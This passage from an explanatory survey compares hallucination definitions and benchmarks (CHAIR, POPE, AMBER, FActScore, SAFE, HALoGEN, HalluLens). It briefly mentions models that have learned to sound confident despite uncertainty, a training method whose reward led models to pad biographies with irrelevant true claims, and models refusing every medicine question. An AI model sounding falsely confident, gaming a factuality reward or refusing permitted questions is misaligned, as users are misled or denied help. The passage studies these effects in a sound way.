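The two cases differ in how complete W is for the question, and in whether the model could see it. These differences don't always go together. If an evaluator had a full register of the teacher's jobs, W would be complete and the Kenya claim would be false, but the model still couldn't have seen the register. A photograph can also leave W incomplete. In *Hallucinations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Fuxiao Liu (2025) gives the example of a picture of someone walking down a street, which a model describes as "He is heading to work". The picture neither supports nor refutes this, so researchers who study whether one text follows from another would call the claim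 "neutral" rather than "entailed" or "contradicted". The dissertation sets such claims aside, noting that annotators may disagree about them, and concentrates on objects that can be checked against the image.

The table shows which of six claims each definition counts as hallucinations. The definitions by Huang and colleagues and by Bang and colleagues are for text, so the photograph counts as part of the input in the last two rows.

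| Claim | Huang and colleagues | Bang and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| In late 2024: the latest Summer Olympics were in Tokyo | Yes | No, if the training data ends before the Paris Games | Depends on the date of W |
| Edison invented the light bulb | Yes | No, if some training text supports it | Yes |
| Storyhouse has a unique collection of novels | Yes | Yes | Only if W shows that there is no such shop |
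| The teacher ran a school in Kenya | Yes | Yes, unless some training text supports it | No, unknown |
| The photograph shows a bench | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The woman with the dog is waiting for her sister | Yes | Yes | No, unknown |

The three definitions agree only about the bench.

### What "unknown" lets through

The Kenya row shows the most serious problem with Liu and colleagues' definition. A model could invent details about any number of private people, and none of the inventions would count as hallucinations as long as the evaluator had no records of those people's lives. Training a model to do well on this measure might reduce its checkable mistakes while leaving just as many uncheckable ones.

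Liu and colleagues answer that the reference world W must be bounded, specific to the task, and versioned, so evaluators should state which facts it contains and as of what date. Versioning works well for the Olympics, where Tokyo is the right answer if W is dated September 2023 but wrong if it is dated December 2024. An evaluator can therefore separate outdated answers from invented ones, much as Bang and colleagues want to, without seeing the training data.

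Bounding W helps much less with the teacher. It lets a benchmark include only people whose careers are fully documented, which makes its scores more trustworthy. But when a user asks about a private person, no such record exists, and bounding W only makes it explicit that the benchmark doesn't cover this case.

They could also reply that the fault in the Kenya story isn't hallucination. They distinguish hallucination, where the model's picture of the world is wrong, from "incentive errors", where a model may register its own uncertainty but has learned to sound confident anyway. An invented career might well be an incentive error. However, either fault could produce the same false sentence, and their formula uses only the claims in the output, so it can't distinguish the two without evidence about what happened inside the model.

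### When only speakers of a language can check

Sometimes a reference for checking a claim exists, but nobody has written all of it down. In *FFE-HALLU*, Hosseini, Yousefzadeh and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) studied invented Persian idioms and proverbs. They count a phrase as a hallucination if a model presents it as an established Persian expression and it isn't one. In one test, they gave models the meaning of an idiom and asked for the idiom. For "someone who considers themselves superior to others", one model produced a phrase that translates as "a mouse in a haystack", which is not a Persian idiom. The real idiom translates as "a special thread spun separately". They counted a real idiom with the wrong meaning as incorrect, but not as a hallucination.

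The paper argues that fact-checking against outside sources can't reliably identify invented idioms. A dictionary can confirm that an idiom exists, but a phrase missing from it may still be in use. Two native speakers therefore judged every answer, and a third settled disagreements. When the models worked from 200 meanings written by people, the share of hallucinated answers ranged from 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 69.5% for Qwen3-235B. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

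Hosseini and colleagues also tested whether AI judges could replace the speakers. They gave GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro access to web search and asked them to label the same answers. The judges agreed with the human labels between 58% and 79% of the time, depending on the task and on which model had written the answers. GPT-4.1 often mislabeled an invented idiom as a real one with the wrong meaning.

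Asking a model directly was no more reliable. The researchers made 200 fake idioms, some by changing one word of a real one, such as "the sun won't stay behind the clouds" from "the moon won't stay behind the clouds". They asked each model about every fake twice, once whether it was real and once whether it was fake. DeepSeek-V3 accepted 63% of the fakes under one wording and 3.5% under the other.

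These claims are hard to check by searching, but millions of Persian speakers could help check them. In the terms of Liu and colleagues, an evaluator can define W as the expressions that a panel of speakers recognizes, which changes many "unknown" labels to "false". Two or three speakers might not know a regional proverb, so a few of the supposed inventions could be real. A larger panel would reduce that risk. An evaluator couldn't assemble a similar panel for the teacher, because perhaps only a dozen people ever knew his or her career well.

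### Worlds in which every answer is known

Another way to deal with unknown labels is to build an artificial environment first and then ask questions about it. *HalluWorld*, which shares several authors with Liu and colleagues' paper, does this with three kinds of environment. It has 839 questions about small grid worlds with objects, doors, fire and floods, 350 about chess positions, and 529 about records of an AI agent's work on a Linux computer. Software computes the correct answers for the grids from their stored state, and a chess engine computes them for the chess positions. A language model wrote the Linux questions and answers using logs of how the files had changed, so those labels are somewhat less certain.

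The researchers can vary W, V and P separately. To test the conflict policy, they add notice boards and signposts that contradict what the model can see, under the rule that its own observations take priority. Even strong models partly deferred to a false signpost. Accurate written information could also mislead Claude Opus 4.6, which made more errors in another level with an accurate notice board (42.0%) than without one (28.4%).

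The questions closest to the teacher's case are about things the model hasn't been shown. In one level, four sealed rooms adjoin a central hub. A notice board describes the rooms, but the model is never shown their interiors, and the level tests whether it will answer that it can't tell what they contain. The designers left such questions out of the chess environment because the board always shows the whole position.

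In the grid worlds, the best models of early 2026 handled uncertainty almost perfectly. GPT-5.5 answered 0.1% of these questions wrong and OpenAI's o3 0.3%, but both were wrong on 23.1% of them in the Linux records. Faulty labels could account for some of those errors but probably not for most of the gap, because GPT-5.5 was wrong on only about 1% to 3% of the other questions that the same method produced about these records. The records can run to 60,000 characters, and establishing that something is missing from that much text is presumably harder than seeing that a door is shut.

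These questions also suggest a way to close the gap in the definition. A model that guesses what is in a sealed room may be right by luck, and under Liu and colleagues' formula a true claim is never a hallucination. *HalluWorld* still marks the guess as wrong if the correct answer is "can't determine". In effect, it judges a second claim, that the evidence settles the question, and that claim is false even when the guess is right. An evaluator could treat the Kenya story the same way, since stating a detail of somebody's life as plain fact implies having grounds for it.

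*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) builds a test around this idea. It argues that most evaluations check only whether an answer is correct, and so treat a confident error the same as a suitably cautious one. The test fixes in advance what information is available for each question, then evaluates whether the response was appropriate given that information. For some questions, the supplied document doesn't contain the requested value.

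By this standard, the Kenya story is a fault whether or not the teacher ever went there. The evaluator only needs to know that the model had no information about the teacher's career. That is hard to establish for a real person, whose name might appear somewhere in trillions of words of training text, and much easier for an invented teacher or bookshop.

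## How is a mismatch between text and image measured?

When a user supplies a photograph, an evaluator knows what the model had to describe. People can list the objects in the photograph once, and a program can then compare any number of descriptions with that list. There is no similar list of facts for checking what a model writes about the retired schoolteacher's career.

At first, researchers took the lists from MSCOCO, a public collection of everyday photographs in which annotators had already marked objects from 80 categories, such as "person", "dog" and "bench". People had also written captions for the photographs.

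### Counting the objects in a caption

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, used these annotations for a measure called CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance. A program reads a caption, turns plurals into singulars, and matches words to the 80 categories with a list of synonyms. It counts "player" as a person, for example, and doesn't count a "hot dog" as a dog. An object in the caption is hallucinated if it appears neither among the marked objects nor in the captions that people wrote for the same photograph. CHAIR gives two rates, one per object mentioned and one per sentence:

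CHAIRᵢ = hallucinated objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIRₛ = sentences with a hallucinated object / all sentences

Suppose a model describes the photograph of the park in three sentences: "A woman is walking a dog along a path. A bicycle leans against a tree. There is a bench in the shade." Suppose too that the photograph shows everything except the bench. Four words match MSCOCO categories: woman (as "person"), dog, bicycle and bench. "Path", "tree" and "shade" match none, so the program skips them. One object in four is hallucinated, and one sentence in three contains a hallucinated object:

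CHAIRᵢ = 1/4 = 25%

CHAIRₛ = 1/3 ≈ 33%

Many later papers count whole captions instead of sentences in the second formula. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) does this for models instructed to describe the image in detail. By that count, the park description scores 100%, because it is a single caption with an error.

The program needs both the marked objects and the human captions because each is incomplete. Annotators marked dining tables but not coffee tables, so a program using only the marked objects would count "table" as an error in many correct captions. Using only the human captions would also produce false errors, since people rarely mention everything in a photograph.

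The captioning systems of 2018 wrote one sentence per photograph. On a standard test set, between 7.4% and 17.7% of those sentences contained a hallucinated object. Older measures, which score how closely a caption resembles human ones, had partly hidden the problem. For a photograph of a woman on the phone, one system added that she was sitting on a bench, though there was no bench. Its caption scored 0.87 on CIDEr, one of these measures, while a correct caption that said only that she was on the phone scored 0.54. Training the TopDown system directly for a high CIDEr score raised its share of hallucinated captions from 8.4% to 13.6%.

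Chatbots write much longer descriptions, and CHAIR scores depend heavily on the instruction and the length of the answer. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) gave five models two similar instructions. The model LLaVA hallucinated 10.5% of the objects it mentioned when asked for "a short caption" and 18.8% when asked for "a brief description". Its average answer also grew from 64 words to 91.

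InstructBLIP did best, with about 2.5% of objects hallucinated under both instructions, but its answers were only about eight words long. *When Instruction-Visual Binding Weakens* (2026) reports 14.2% for InstructBLIP in open-ended descriptions, even with a method that reduces hallucination. Longer answers probably explain most of that difference, since a model can get an excellent CHAIR score by writing very little.

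### Asking about one object at a time

Li and colleagues therefore stopped parsing captions and asked yes/no questions instead, such as "Is there a bench in the image?" Their benchmark, POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), uses 500 MSCOCO photographs with six questions each, three about objects in the image and three about absent objects. To score an answer, the program only has to find "yes" or "no" in it.

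POPE has three versions, which differ in how they choose the absent objects:

- In the random version, a program picks any absent objects, so the question about the park might be whether it contains a toaster.
- In the popular version, it picks the absent objects that are most common in the whole collection.
- In the adversarial version, it picks the absent objects that most often appear alongside the ones in the photograph. A park with a woman and a dog might prompt a question about a frisbee.

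The last two versions test for a weakness that Li and colleagues had found in captions, where roughly half of the objects that models hallucinated were among the ten most common in MSCOCO. InstructBLIP, again the best model, answered 88.7% of questions correctly in the random version, 81.4% in the popular version and 74.4% in the adversarial one.

Half of POPE's questions are about objects that are not in the image, so a model that always answers "yes" gets half of the questions wrong. If the questions were only about present objects, the same model would get a perfect score without using the image. MultiModal-GPT answered "yes" to every question in the popular and adversarial versions, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. Two of the other four models also answered "yes" more than 95% of the time.

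POPE's main score is more forgiving than accuracy. This score, F1, combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) with recall (the share of present objects that get a "yes"). A model that always answers "yes" has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, so

F1 = 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) ≈ 67%

An F1 score of 67% on POPE may therefore mean that the model can't distinguish present objects from absent ones at all.

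LLaVA answered "yes" to nearly everything, which also weakens one of the arguments for POPE. Li and colleagues report that POPE is less sensitive to wording than CHAIR, because LLaVA's F1 score stayed between 66.7% and 68.7% across four wordings of the question. But answering "yes" almost every time keeps LLaVA's score near 67% however the question is phrased. A model that sometimes answered "no" would have been a better test.

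There is better evidence that the yes/no answers match what models write in their own words. InstructBLIP answered "no" about 1,303 objects and mentioned none of them in its captions. MiniGPT-4 answered "no" about 1,445 and mentioned only five of them.

### Attributes, relations and coverage

CHAIR and POPE test only whether objects are present. In *AMBER*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) added questions about attributes and relations, and also scored free descriptions. They collected 1,004 photographs, mostly to avoid ones that models had already seen in training, and annotated every visible object, including background such as carpets and floors.

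AMBER's yes/no questions about attributes cover the state of objects (such as their color), how many there are, and what a person or animal is doing. The questions about relations cover only whether two objects are in direct contact, so a model could answer them correctly and still place a bicycle on the wrong side of a path in its description.

Wang and colleagues also calculate F1 differently from POPE. They base precision and recall on the questions whose correct answer is "no", so a model that always answers "yes" has a recall of zero. LLaVA correctly rejected only 4.4% of the absent objects. GPT-4V, the strongest model they tested, had F1 scores of 94.5% for the presence of objects, 82.2% for attributes and 83.2% for relations.

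For free descriptions, a program extracts the nouns and keeps those that appear somewhere in AMBER's list of annotated objects. If R is the set of objects left in the description and A is the set that annotators listed for that photograph, then

CHAIR = 1 − |R ∩ A| / |R|

Cover = |R ∩ A| / |A|

CHAIR is the share of objects mentioned in a description that are not in the image, and Cover is the share of annotated objects that the description mentions. Hal is the share of descriptions with at least one hallucinated object. Cog is the share of mentioned objects that annotators had predicted a model would hallucinate in that image.

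Suppose AMBER's annotators had listed eight things in the park: the woman, dog, path, bicycle, tree, grass, sky and a fence. The three-sentence description mentions five of them, plus the bench. If AMBER's list of object words includes "bench" but not "shade", CHAIR is 1 − 5/6, or about 17%, and Cover is 5/8, or about 63%. The original CHAIR gave the same text 25% because it didn't count the path or the tree.

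Cover makes it harder for a model to score well by writing very little. A single hallucination rate can also mislead, because which model hallucinates less can depend on whether errors are counted per object or per description. GPT-4V had a slightly lower CHAIR score than Qwen-VL (4.6% against 5.5%), but more of its descriptions contained an error (30.7% against 23.6%). It also mentioned more of the annotated objects (67.1% against 49.4%).

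In free descriptions, AMBER still scores only objects, so "a red bicycle" would pass even if the bicycle were blue. GIFT, a newer benchmark used in *PLANE* (2026), covers all three types of error. Its parser breaks a description into triplets, which could link two objects by a relation, such as "bicycle – against – tree". *PLANE* also counts the triplets each model produces, to check that fewer errors aren't just the result of shorter answers.

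### The annotations are not the photograph

All of these programs compare text with what annotators recorded about the photograph, not with the photograph itself. If the annotators overlooked a person behind a window, the programs count a model's correct mention of that person as a hallucination.

Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, had two people relabel the objects in all 500 POPE photographs to find out how often the annotations are wrong. Of the questions whose official answer was "yes", 9.3% had the wrong answer and another 13.8% were ambiguous. Annotators had marked a scooter as a motorcycle, and parsley on a plate as broccoli. The "no" answers were more reliable, with 1.7% wrong and 4.3% ambiguous. Some of these errors involved objects that were easy to miss, such as chairs behind a tennis player and a sliver of carrot in coleslaw.

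Half of POPE's official answers are "yes" and half are "no", so overall about 5.5% are wrong and 9% are ambiguous. A person who made no mistakes would score at most 94.5%, and only about 85% if all their answers to the ambiguous questions were marked wrong. The 17 models that Neuhaus and Hein tested had average accuracies between 87% and 91%, so it was hard to tell from the original labels which model made the fewest mistakes.

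Correcting the labels and dropping the ambiguous questions changed the ranking considerably. The table shows four of the models, with scores averaged over the three versions of POPE.

| Model | Share of "yes" answers on POPE | F1 with original labels (rank) | F1 with corrected labels (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 54.0% | 90.1% (1st) | 91.3% (10th) |
| Ovis2-4B | 46.0% | 89.9% (3rd) | 94.2% (1st) |
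| InternVL2.5-78B | 43.7% | 88.7% (12th) | 94.1% (2nd) |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 41.2% | 87.4% (14th) | 92.9% (4th) |

The original labels favored models that answered "yes" readily, because a model got credit for agreeing that the parsley was broccoli and lost a point for correctly answering "no". The label errors also hid some hallucinations. In the random version, the number of false "yes" answers almost doubled for most models once the labels were corrected.

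The ambiguous questions are a different problem, because looking more closely at the photograph doesn't settle them. Whether the teddy bear counts as a "bear" depends on a definition, and MSCOCO's annotators didn't apply one consistently. *DASH* (2025) reports that 22.6% of the photographs it re-examined, in which models still gave false "yes" answers on POPE, were ambiguous. It concludes that POPE is saturated, meaning that it can no longer distinguish good models from better ones.

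Open descriptions go beyond the annotations more often than yes/no questions do. *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (2022) explains that CHAIR recognizes only objects on a fixed list. If a model adds a fountain to its description of a park, its CHAIR score doesn't change, because MSCOCO has no category for fountains, even though anyone with the photograph could see the mistake. AMBER's longer list catches more invented objects, but the program still ignores any noun outside it.

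CHAIR is arbitrary in how it treats claims that can't be checked against the photograph. Suppose the model adds that the woman has a laptop in her closed backpack, which Ji and colleagues would call an extrinsic object hallucination. CHAIR counts the laptop as an error because "laptop" is an MSCOCO category and nobody recorded one in this photograph. If the model adds that the woman is on her way home from work, CHAIR doesn't count the claim at all. A low CHAIR score is therefore a poor indication of how much unverifiable detail a description contains.

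Efforts to make a test's labels more accurate can make the test less representative. When Wang and colleagues built AMBER, they discarded photographs that were too difficult to annotate accurately. This made the labels more trustworthy, but it also removed many of the pictures in which an ordinary user would have trouble spotting a mistake.

Replacing the annotators with software can make the scores harder to interpret. When Li and colleagues built a version of POPE in which a program called SEEM identified the objects, MiniGPT-4's F1 score on the adversarial questions fell from 71.4% to 62.7%. They attribute the drop to SEEM's finer division of the scene, which makes the questions harder. Mistakes by SEEM could also have contributed, in which case the benchmark partly measures whether MiniGPT-4 agrees with SEEM.

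### Where current models stand

Researchers still report POPE and CHAIR scores, but often for old models. *PLANE* and *When Instruction-Visual Binding Weakens*, both from late 2026, test their methods on LLaVA-1.5, which dates from 2023. Such results can show whether a method reduces hallucination in that model, but they are poor evidence about the models people use now.

Newer tests mostly ask precise questions about difficult visual details. *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026) includes tasks such as counting separate regions and finding shapes that appear only once. GPT-5.5, the best of six models, solved 9 of the 85 problems (10.6%), while three people averaged 96.1%. Successors to the tested models have since been released.

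*HumanSightBench* (November 2026) covers 21 visual abilities with 2,876 items and includes a more recent model, GPT-6-Astra. Before the researchers added GPT-6-Astra, all eight models had failed 16% of the items, and 61.8% of the counting items, in each of three attempts. GPT-6-Astra came first outright in 11 of the 21 abilities but trailed another model at perceiving color. The best score for recognizing text in pictures was only 45.3%.

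Simpler questions give a very different impression. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that most people can answer easily, some about images and some only about text. One image question shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front aren't steaming. Another asks for the color of the third letter in each word of a neon sign.

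The questions come in families of four close variants. Each family is based on a question that at least one of five models had answered wrongly in four attempts during May and June 2026. That original question also had to be easy to explain, solvable without expertise, and surprising for a leading model to fail.

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The best five answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. On a stricter score, which requires a model to be right consistently across repeated tries and across the variants in a family, the same five averaged 85.8%. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4%. Given four tries, all five could solve every family, so they had the ability but didn't use it reliably. For someone checking a description, one correct answer about a picture is therefore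 weak evidence that the next will be correct.

Kelly and colleagues chose questions that some model had already answered incorrectly, so these error rates are probably higher than for easy questions in general. Comparisons within the test are more informative. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, but this share depends partly on how many of the questions involve an image, so it isn't a failure rate for images. However, letting the models reason for longer helped far less with visual perception than with text and symbols, which suggests that many of the errors arise when the model perceives the image rather than when it reasons about it.

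The strongest models' near-perfect scores in *HalluWorld* on questions about what they could directly observe therefore don't seem to carry over to photographs. Miscounting mugs is also a different error from inventing a bench, and a test made of precise questions can't measure how often a current model invents objects when a user just asks for a description.

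## How is fabrication measured when no source is supplied?

CHAIR and POPE check a model's claims about an image against a list of the objects in it. Answers from memory have no such list, so researchers mainly use two other methods. They split the answer into atomic claims and look each one up afterwards, or they ask about something that doesn't exist, in which case any description of it must be invented.

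### Looking up one claim at a time

In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked three chatbots for biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages. They scored atomic claims instead of sentences because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. For example, "The teacher spent two years in the 1980s running a school in Kenya" contains separate claims about the job, the country, the decade and the length of the stay.

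If A is the set of claims in an answer y, and C is the reference (here Wikipedia), the score of one answer is

f(y) = claims in A that C supports / all claims in A

A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the answers in which it didn't decline to respond.

A language model drafted a list of claims, and annotators corrected it. Other annotators then searched Wikipedia and marked each claim as supported, not supported or irrelevant. Two people labelled a tenth of the data, and they agreed 88% to 96% of the time, depending on the chatbot. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the people who appear most often in training text to 16% for the rarest. These systems date from 2022 and 2023, so the scores are out of date.

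Checking a biography by hand cost about $4, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version. A program retrieves Wikipedia passages, and a language model judges each claim. The best variant for each chatbot came within two percentage points of the score from human checking. But these scores are averages, in which wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel out, so individual verdicts can be much less reliable.

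The label "not supported" also covers very different situations. Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported claims, and in 13 cases a passage in Wikipedia contradicted the claim. In another seven, the annotators relied on the absence of the information from Wikipedia. One biography placed the actress Julia Faye in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*, but her page doesn't mention the film and the film's page doesn't mention her. This is decent evidence against the claim, since pages about films usually list the cast. Another biography stated that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had given money to charities. Many people give to charity without Wikipedia recording it, so the lack of any mention on his page is very little evidence against the claim.

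### Forty claims, two scores

Suppose a chatbot writes a biography of a former education minister, and an evaluator splits it into 40 claims. The reference supports 30 of them and contradicts 4, and the evaluator finds nothing about the other 6. If "not found" counts as an error, precision is

30 / 40 = 75%

If the evaluator drops those six claims, it is

30 / (30 + 4) ≈ 88%

The difference of 13 points comes entirely from claims about which the evaluator learned nothing.

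The choice of rule can also change which model ranks first. Suppose a second chatbot's biography has 20 supported claims, 1 contradicted claim and 19 that the evaluator can't find. It scores 50% under the first rule, 25 points behind the first chatbot, and 95% under the second, 7 points ahead. The second rule rewards a model for inventing details that nobody can check, while the first penalizes it for true details that nobody wrote down. Publishing all three counts would avoid this problem by letting readers calculate either score.

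The score can depend heavily on how unsettled claims are counted. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had GPT-5-mini write roughly a million encyclopedia articles from memory and checked claims from them against reference texts. For subjects with a Wikipedia page, the page supported 68.4% of the claims, contradicted 1.2% and didn't settle 30.5%. Counting the unsettled claims as errors gives a score of 68%. Dropping them, as Saeed and Razniewski do in their definition of precision, gives about 98%.

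### Searching the web

Some of those unsettled claims are probably true and recorded elsewhere. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty that correctly named Taylor Hackford as the director of *The Devil's Advocate*. FActScore marked this claim as unsupported because Flaherty's page doesn't mention it, although the film's page does.

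SAFE, which Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, checks claims against Google Search results. A language model splits the answer into claims and rewrites each one to make sense on its own, for example by replacing "the film" with its title. It discards claims irrelevant to the question. For each remaining claim, it writes search queries, five by default, and decides whether the results support the claim.

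Wei and colleagues also wanted to stop models from scoring well by saying very little. If S is the number of supported claims, T the total number of claims, and K the number of supported claims that a reader is assumed to want, then

P = S / T

R = min(1, S / K)

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

The minister's biography has a precision of 75%. If K is 30, recall is 100% and F1@30 is about 86%. If K is 64, recall falls to 47% and F1@64 to about 58%. Nobody knows how many facts a reader wants, so K is another choice that can change the score. In the original 2024 results, which Bang and colleagues summarize, GPT-4 Turbo had an F1 score of 95.0% with K at 64 but 66.4% with K at 178. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 92.8%, but an F1@64 of 73.5%.

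Zhao and colleagues tested FActScore and SAFE on 786 claims from biographies. Three people with full access to the internet judged each claim, and their majority vote was treated as correct. FActScore agreed with the majority on 70% of the claims and SAFE on 84%. FActScore's result looks much worse than in the original paper, but Min and colleagues had compared average scores, and their annotators could use only Wikipedia. Part of FActScore's disagreement with the majority therefore comes from the change of reference from Wikipedia to the whole internet.

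For each answer, SAFE took almost 29 minutes and cost $0.49. Zhao and colleagues got 89% agreement in about 7 minutes by checking Wikipedia first and running a single Google search for each claim that Wikipedia didn't support. More searching didn't help, partly because the short extracts in search results often leave out context.

They also found that longer answers are less precise. When they asked GPT-4o for biographies of about 100 words, 94.5% of the claims were supported, compared with 90.5% at about 500 words. If one model writes longer answers than another, comparing their precision partly measures length.

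### A separate verifier for each subject

*HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) covers nine tasks, with 10,923 prompts in total, and checks each task with a verifier chosen for it. When a model writes a Python program, the software looks up the packages it imports in the Python Package Index, the public register of Python packages. When a model supplies references for a false claim, such as that chloroquine cures coronavirus, the software searches for their titles in the academic search engine Semantic Scholar. As with court decisions, a missing entry is strong evidence of fabrication.

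One task used by Ravichander and colleagues needs no register to check answers against. The researchers asked models to describe "the famous meeting" between two people whose lives didn't overlap, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt. A language model then classified each answer by whether it described the meeting as real. Its labels matched human labels on 83 of 100 answers. The verifiers for summaries and simplified texts, which can compare the text with a source, matched human labels on 91 and 92 of 100 respectively.

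The 14 models tested are now old, but the differences between tasks are still informative. GPT-4 got 4% of Python packages wrong, 13% of claims in biographies, and 33% of references when it gave any. On yes/no questions with a justification, such as whether 7411 is a prime number, it was wrong 86% of the time. It accepted none of the impossible meetings, while Mixtral accepted 35% and Falcon 78%. A single hallucination rate for GPT-4 would have depended almost entirely on the mix of tasks.

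Ravichander and colleagues then searched large collections of training text for possible sources of the errors. They call an error Type A if the text contained the correct fact, Type B if it contained the wrong claim or a true one in a different context, and Type C if it contained neither. Wrong answers about where US senators studied were often Type A, because the right college was usually in the text. Many invented packages were Type B, with 38% to 72% of them, depending on the model, appearing somewhere in the text, for example as a private module inside someone's project. The pairs of historical figures rarely appeared in the same document, so the models had little basis for the meetings they described.

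Of these tests, this one comes closest to separating facts that a model garbled from facts that it made up, but it has serious limits. Among the models whose packages they traced, only OLMo had public training data, so they used public collections of web text as stand-ins for the other models' data. Finding a package name in the text doesn't prove that its presence there caused the error, and a search for exact wording misses facts that are only implied. The results also depend on the definition of hallucination. Bang and colleagues don't count claims that the training data supports as hallucinations, so they might exclude some of the Type B errors.

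### Asking about things that don't exist

HalluLens, the benchmark by Bang and colleagues, uses both substitutes. Two of its three new tasks cover material from Wikipedia, and the third covers made-up things.

PreciseWikiQA has 5,000 short questions, such as who relieved General Douglas MacArthur in April 1951. The language model Llama 3.1 70B writes the questions and reference answers from Wikipedia pages, half of which are relatively obscure. LongWiki has 250 prompts that need an answer of at least a paragraph, such as one to describe the effects of Cyclone Bejisa on Réunion. A larger Llama model splits each answer into claims and compares them with passages from Wikipedia. If the passages don't settle a claim, it counts as a hallucination.

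NonExistentRefusal tests whether a model makes up information about things that don't exist. For 8,000 of its prompts, a program mixes parts of real names to make new animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, such as the animal "Penapis lusitanica". For another 1,950, language models make up businesses, events and products, and a web search confirms that the names don't exist. The score is the share of answers that treat the made-up thing as real.

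The table gives results for six of the 13 models. The last column is the average for the mixed and made-up names.

| Model | PreciseWikiQA: declined to answer | PreciseWikiQA: wrong when it answered | LongWiki: claims supported | NonExistentRefusal: treated as real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 45.2% | 71.0% | 42.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56.8% | 26.8% | 56.9% | 6.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20.0% | 50.2% | 52.4% | 40.8% |
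| Claude 3 Sonnet | 56.7% | 56.2% | 57.0% | 36.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 15.9% | 78.1% | 52.8% | 29.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 7.8% | 81.2% | 39.5% | 86.4% |

Much stronger models have since replaced all of these, so the scores are a poor guide to current chatbots. But they suggest that knowing many facts and recognizing an unknown name are partly separate abilities, so a test of one is a weak substitute for a test of the other. GPT-4o answered the most questions correctly and wrote the best-supported long answers, yet it treated 66% of the mixed species and medicines as real. Llama 3.1 405B answered fewer questions correctly but treated only 11% of them as real.

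A low score on NonExistentRefusal doesn't always show that a model recognized the name as unfamiliar. Two Gemma models accepted none of the invented medicines, because they refused to discuss any medicine, real or not. PreciseWikiQA has a column for declined answers, without which a model that never answered could appear perfectly honest.

The task also doesn't measure how much a model invents. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* that it measures failure to abstain rather than directly measuring fabricated statements. One Claude model described the invented plant "Koponeniella brandegeei" as a flowering plant native to Mexico, and added that this was about all it could confidently provide. That answer gets the same mark as five confident paragraphs about the plant's leaves, habitat and discovery would.

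Bang and colleagues generate fresh questions for each evaluation because published ones tend to end up in training data. A model that has seen the answers can score well without hallucinating any less elsewhere. Similarly, once "Storyhouse" appears online as an example of a fictional bookshop, a model can learn to reject that one name. A model's hallucination rate typically varied by only about one percentage point across three fresh versions of PreciseWikiQA, so scores should still be comparable when the questions change.

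To check that its mixed species names didn't already exist, the program compared them with a database of about 145,000 entries, but biologists have named well over a million species. A few of the "invented" organisms could therefore be real, though probably too few to change the results much.

### Errors in splitting an answer

Claim-by-claim checking depends on a program that rewrites the model's answer as separate claims, which can change its meaning. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example of a sentence that puts France's population at 64.5 million in 2026, excluding overseas departments. If the program drops the exclusion, a checker may find a different total and reject a correct claim. If the program keeps everything in one claim, a wrong year makes the whole claim count as false. *TriQua* instead separates the main claim from its qualifiers and scores each part.

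This way of splitting answers into claims helps only slightly. On 157 biographies with human labels, its scores differed from the human ones by an average of 8.2 percentage points, compared with 8.5 and 9.0 for two older ways. Another check suggests that splitting is fairly reliable. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers compared 410 extracted claims with the original answers and found that only one misstated the answer and 13 made no sense without the surrounding text. However, some claims may still be too long after splitting. In the error analysis of *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), the checker repeatedly accepted a compound claim when the evidence supported only part of it.

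How the measure counts claims may matter more. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the measure, lists as a basic assumption that every claim has equal weight. An invented murder conviction, like the one in ChatGPT's output about Holmen, therefore lowers the score as much as a wrong year of birth.

These measures also don't test whether a supported claim is useful. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, retested five training methods meant to make models more factual and found almost no significant improvement over the untrained model. One method rewarded the model for every supported claim, and 36% of the biographies it then wrote contained true claims that had nothing to do with the question. When Amatya and colleagues removed irrelevant claims, precision fell by 4 to 15 percentage points for every method that gave long answers.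 SAFE's relevance check is meant to remove such claims, but Zhao and colleagues left it out of their method because it also removes relevant ones.

### When a model is the judge

Almost all of these tests use one language model to judge another. This is risky because both models may have learned the same mistakes, or may rate the same inventions as plausible. Min and colleagues tested this in 2023 by having ChatGPT judge claims from memory. It rated 90% of the claims in ChatGPT's own biographies as true, while human raters put the figure at 58%. It overrated InstructGPT's biographies by more, at 82% against 42.5%, so a bias toward its own writing doesn't explain the result. Giving it passages from Wikipedia lowered its scores to 65% for ChatGPT and 48% for InstructGPT.

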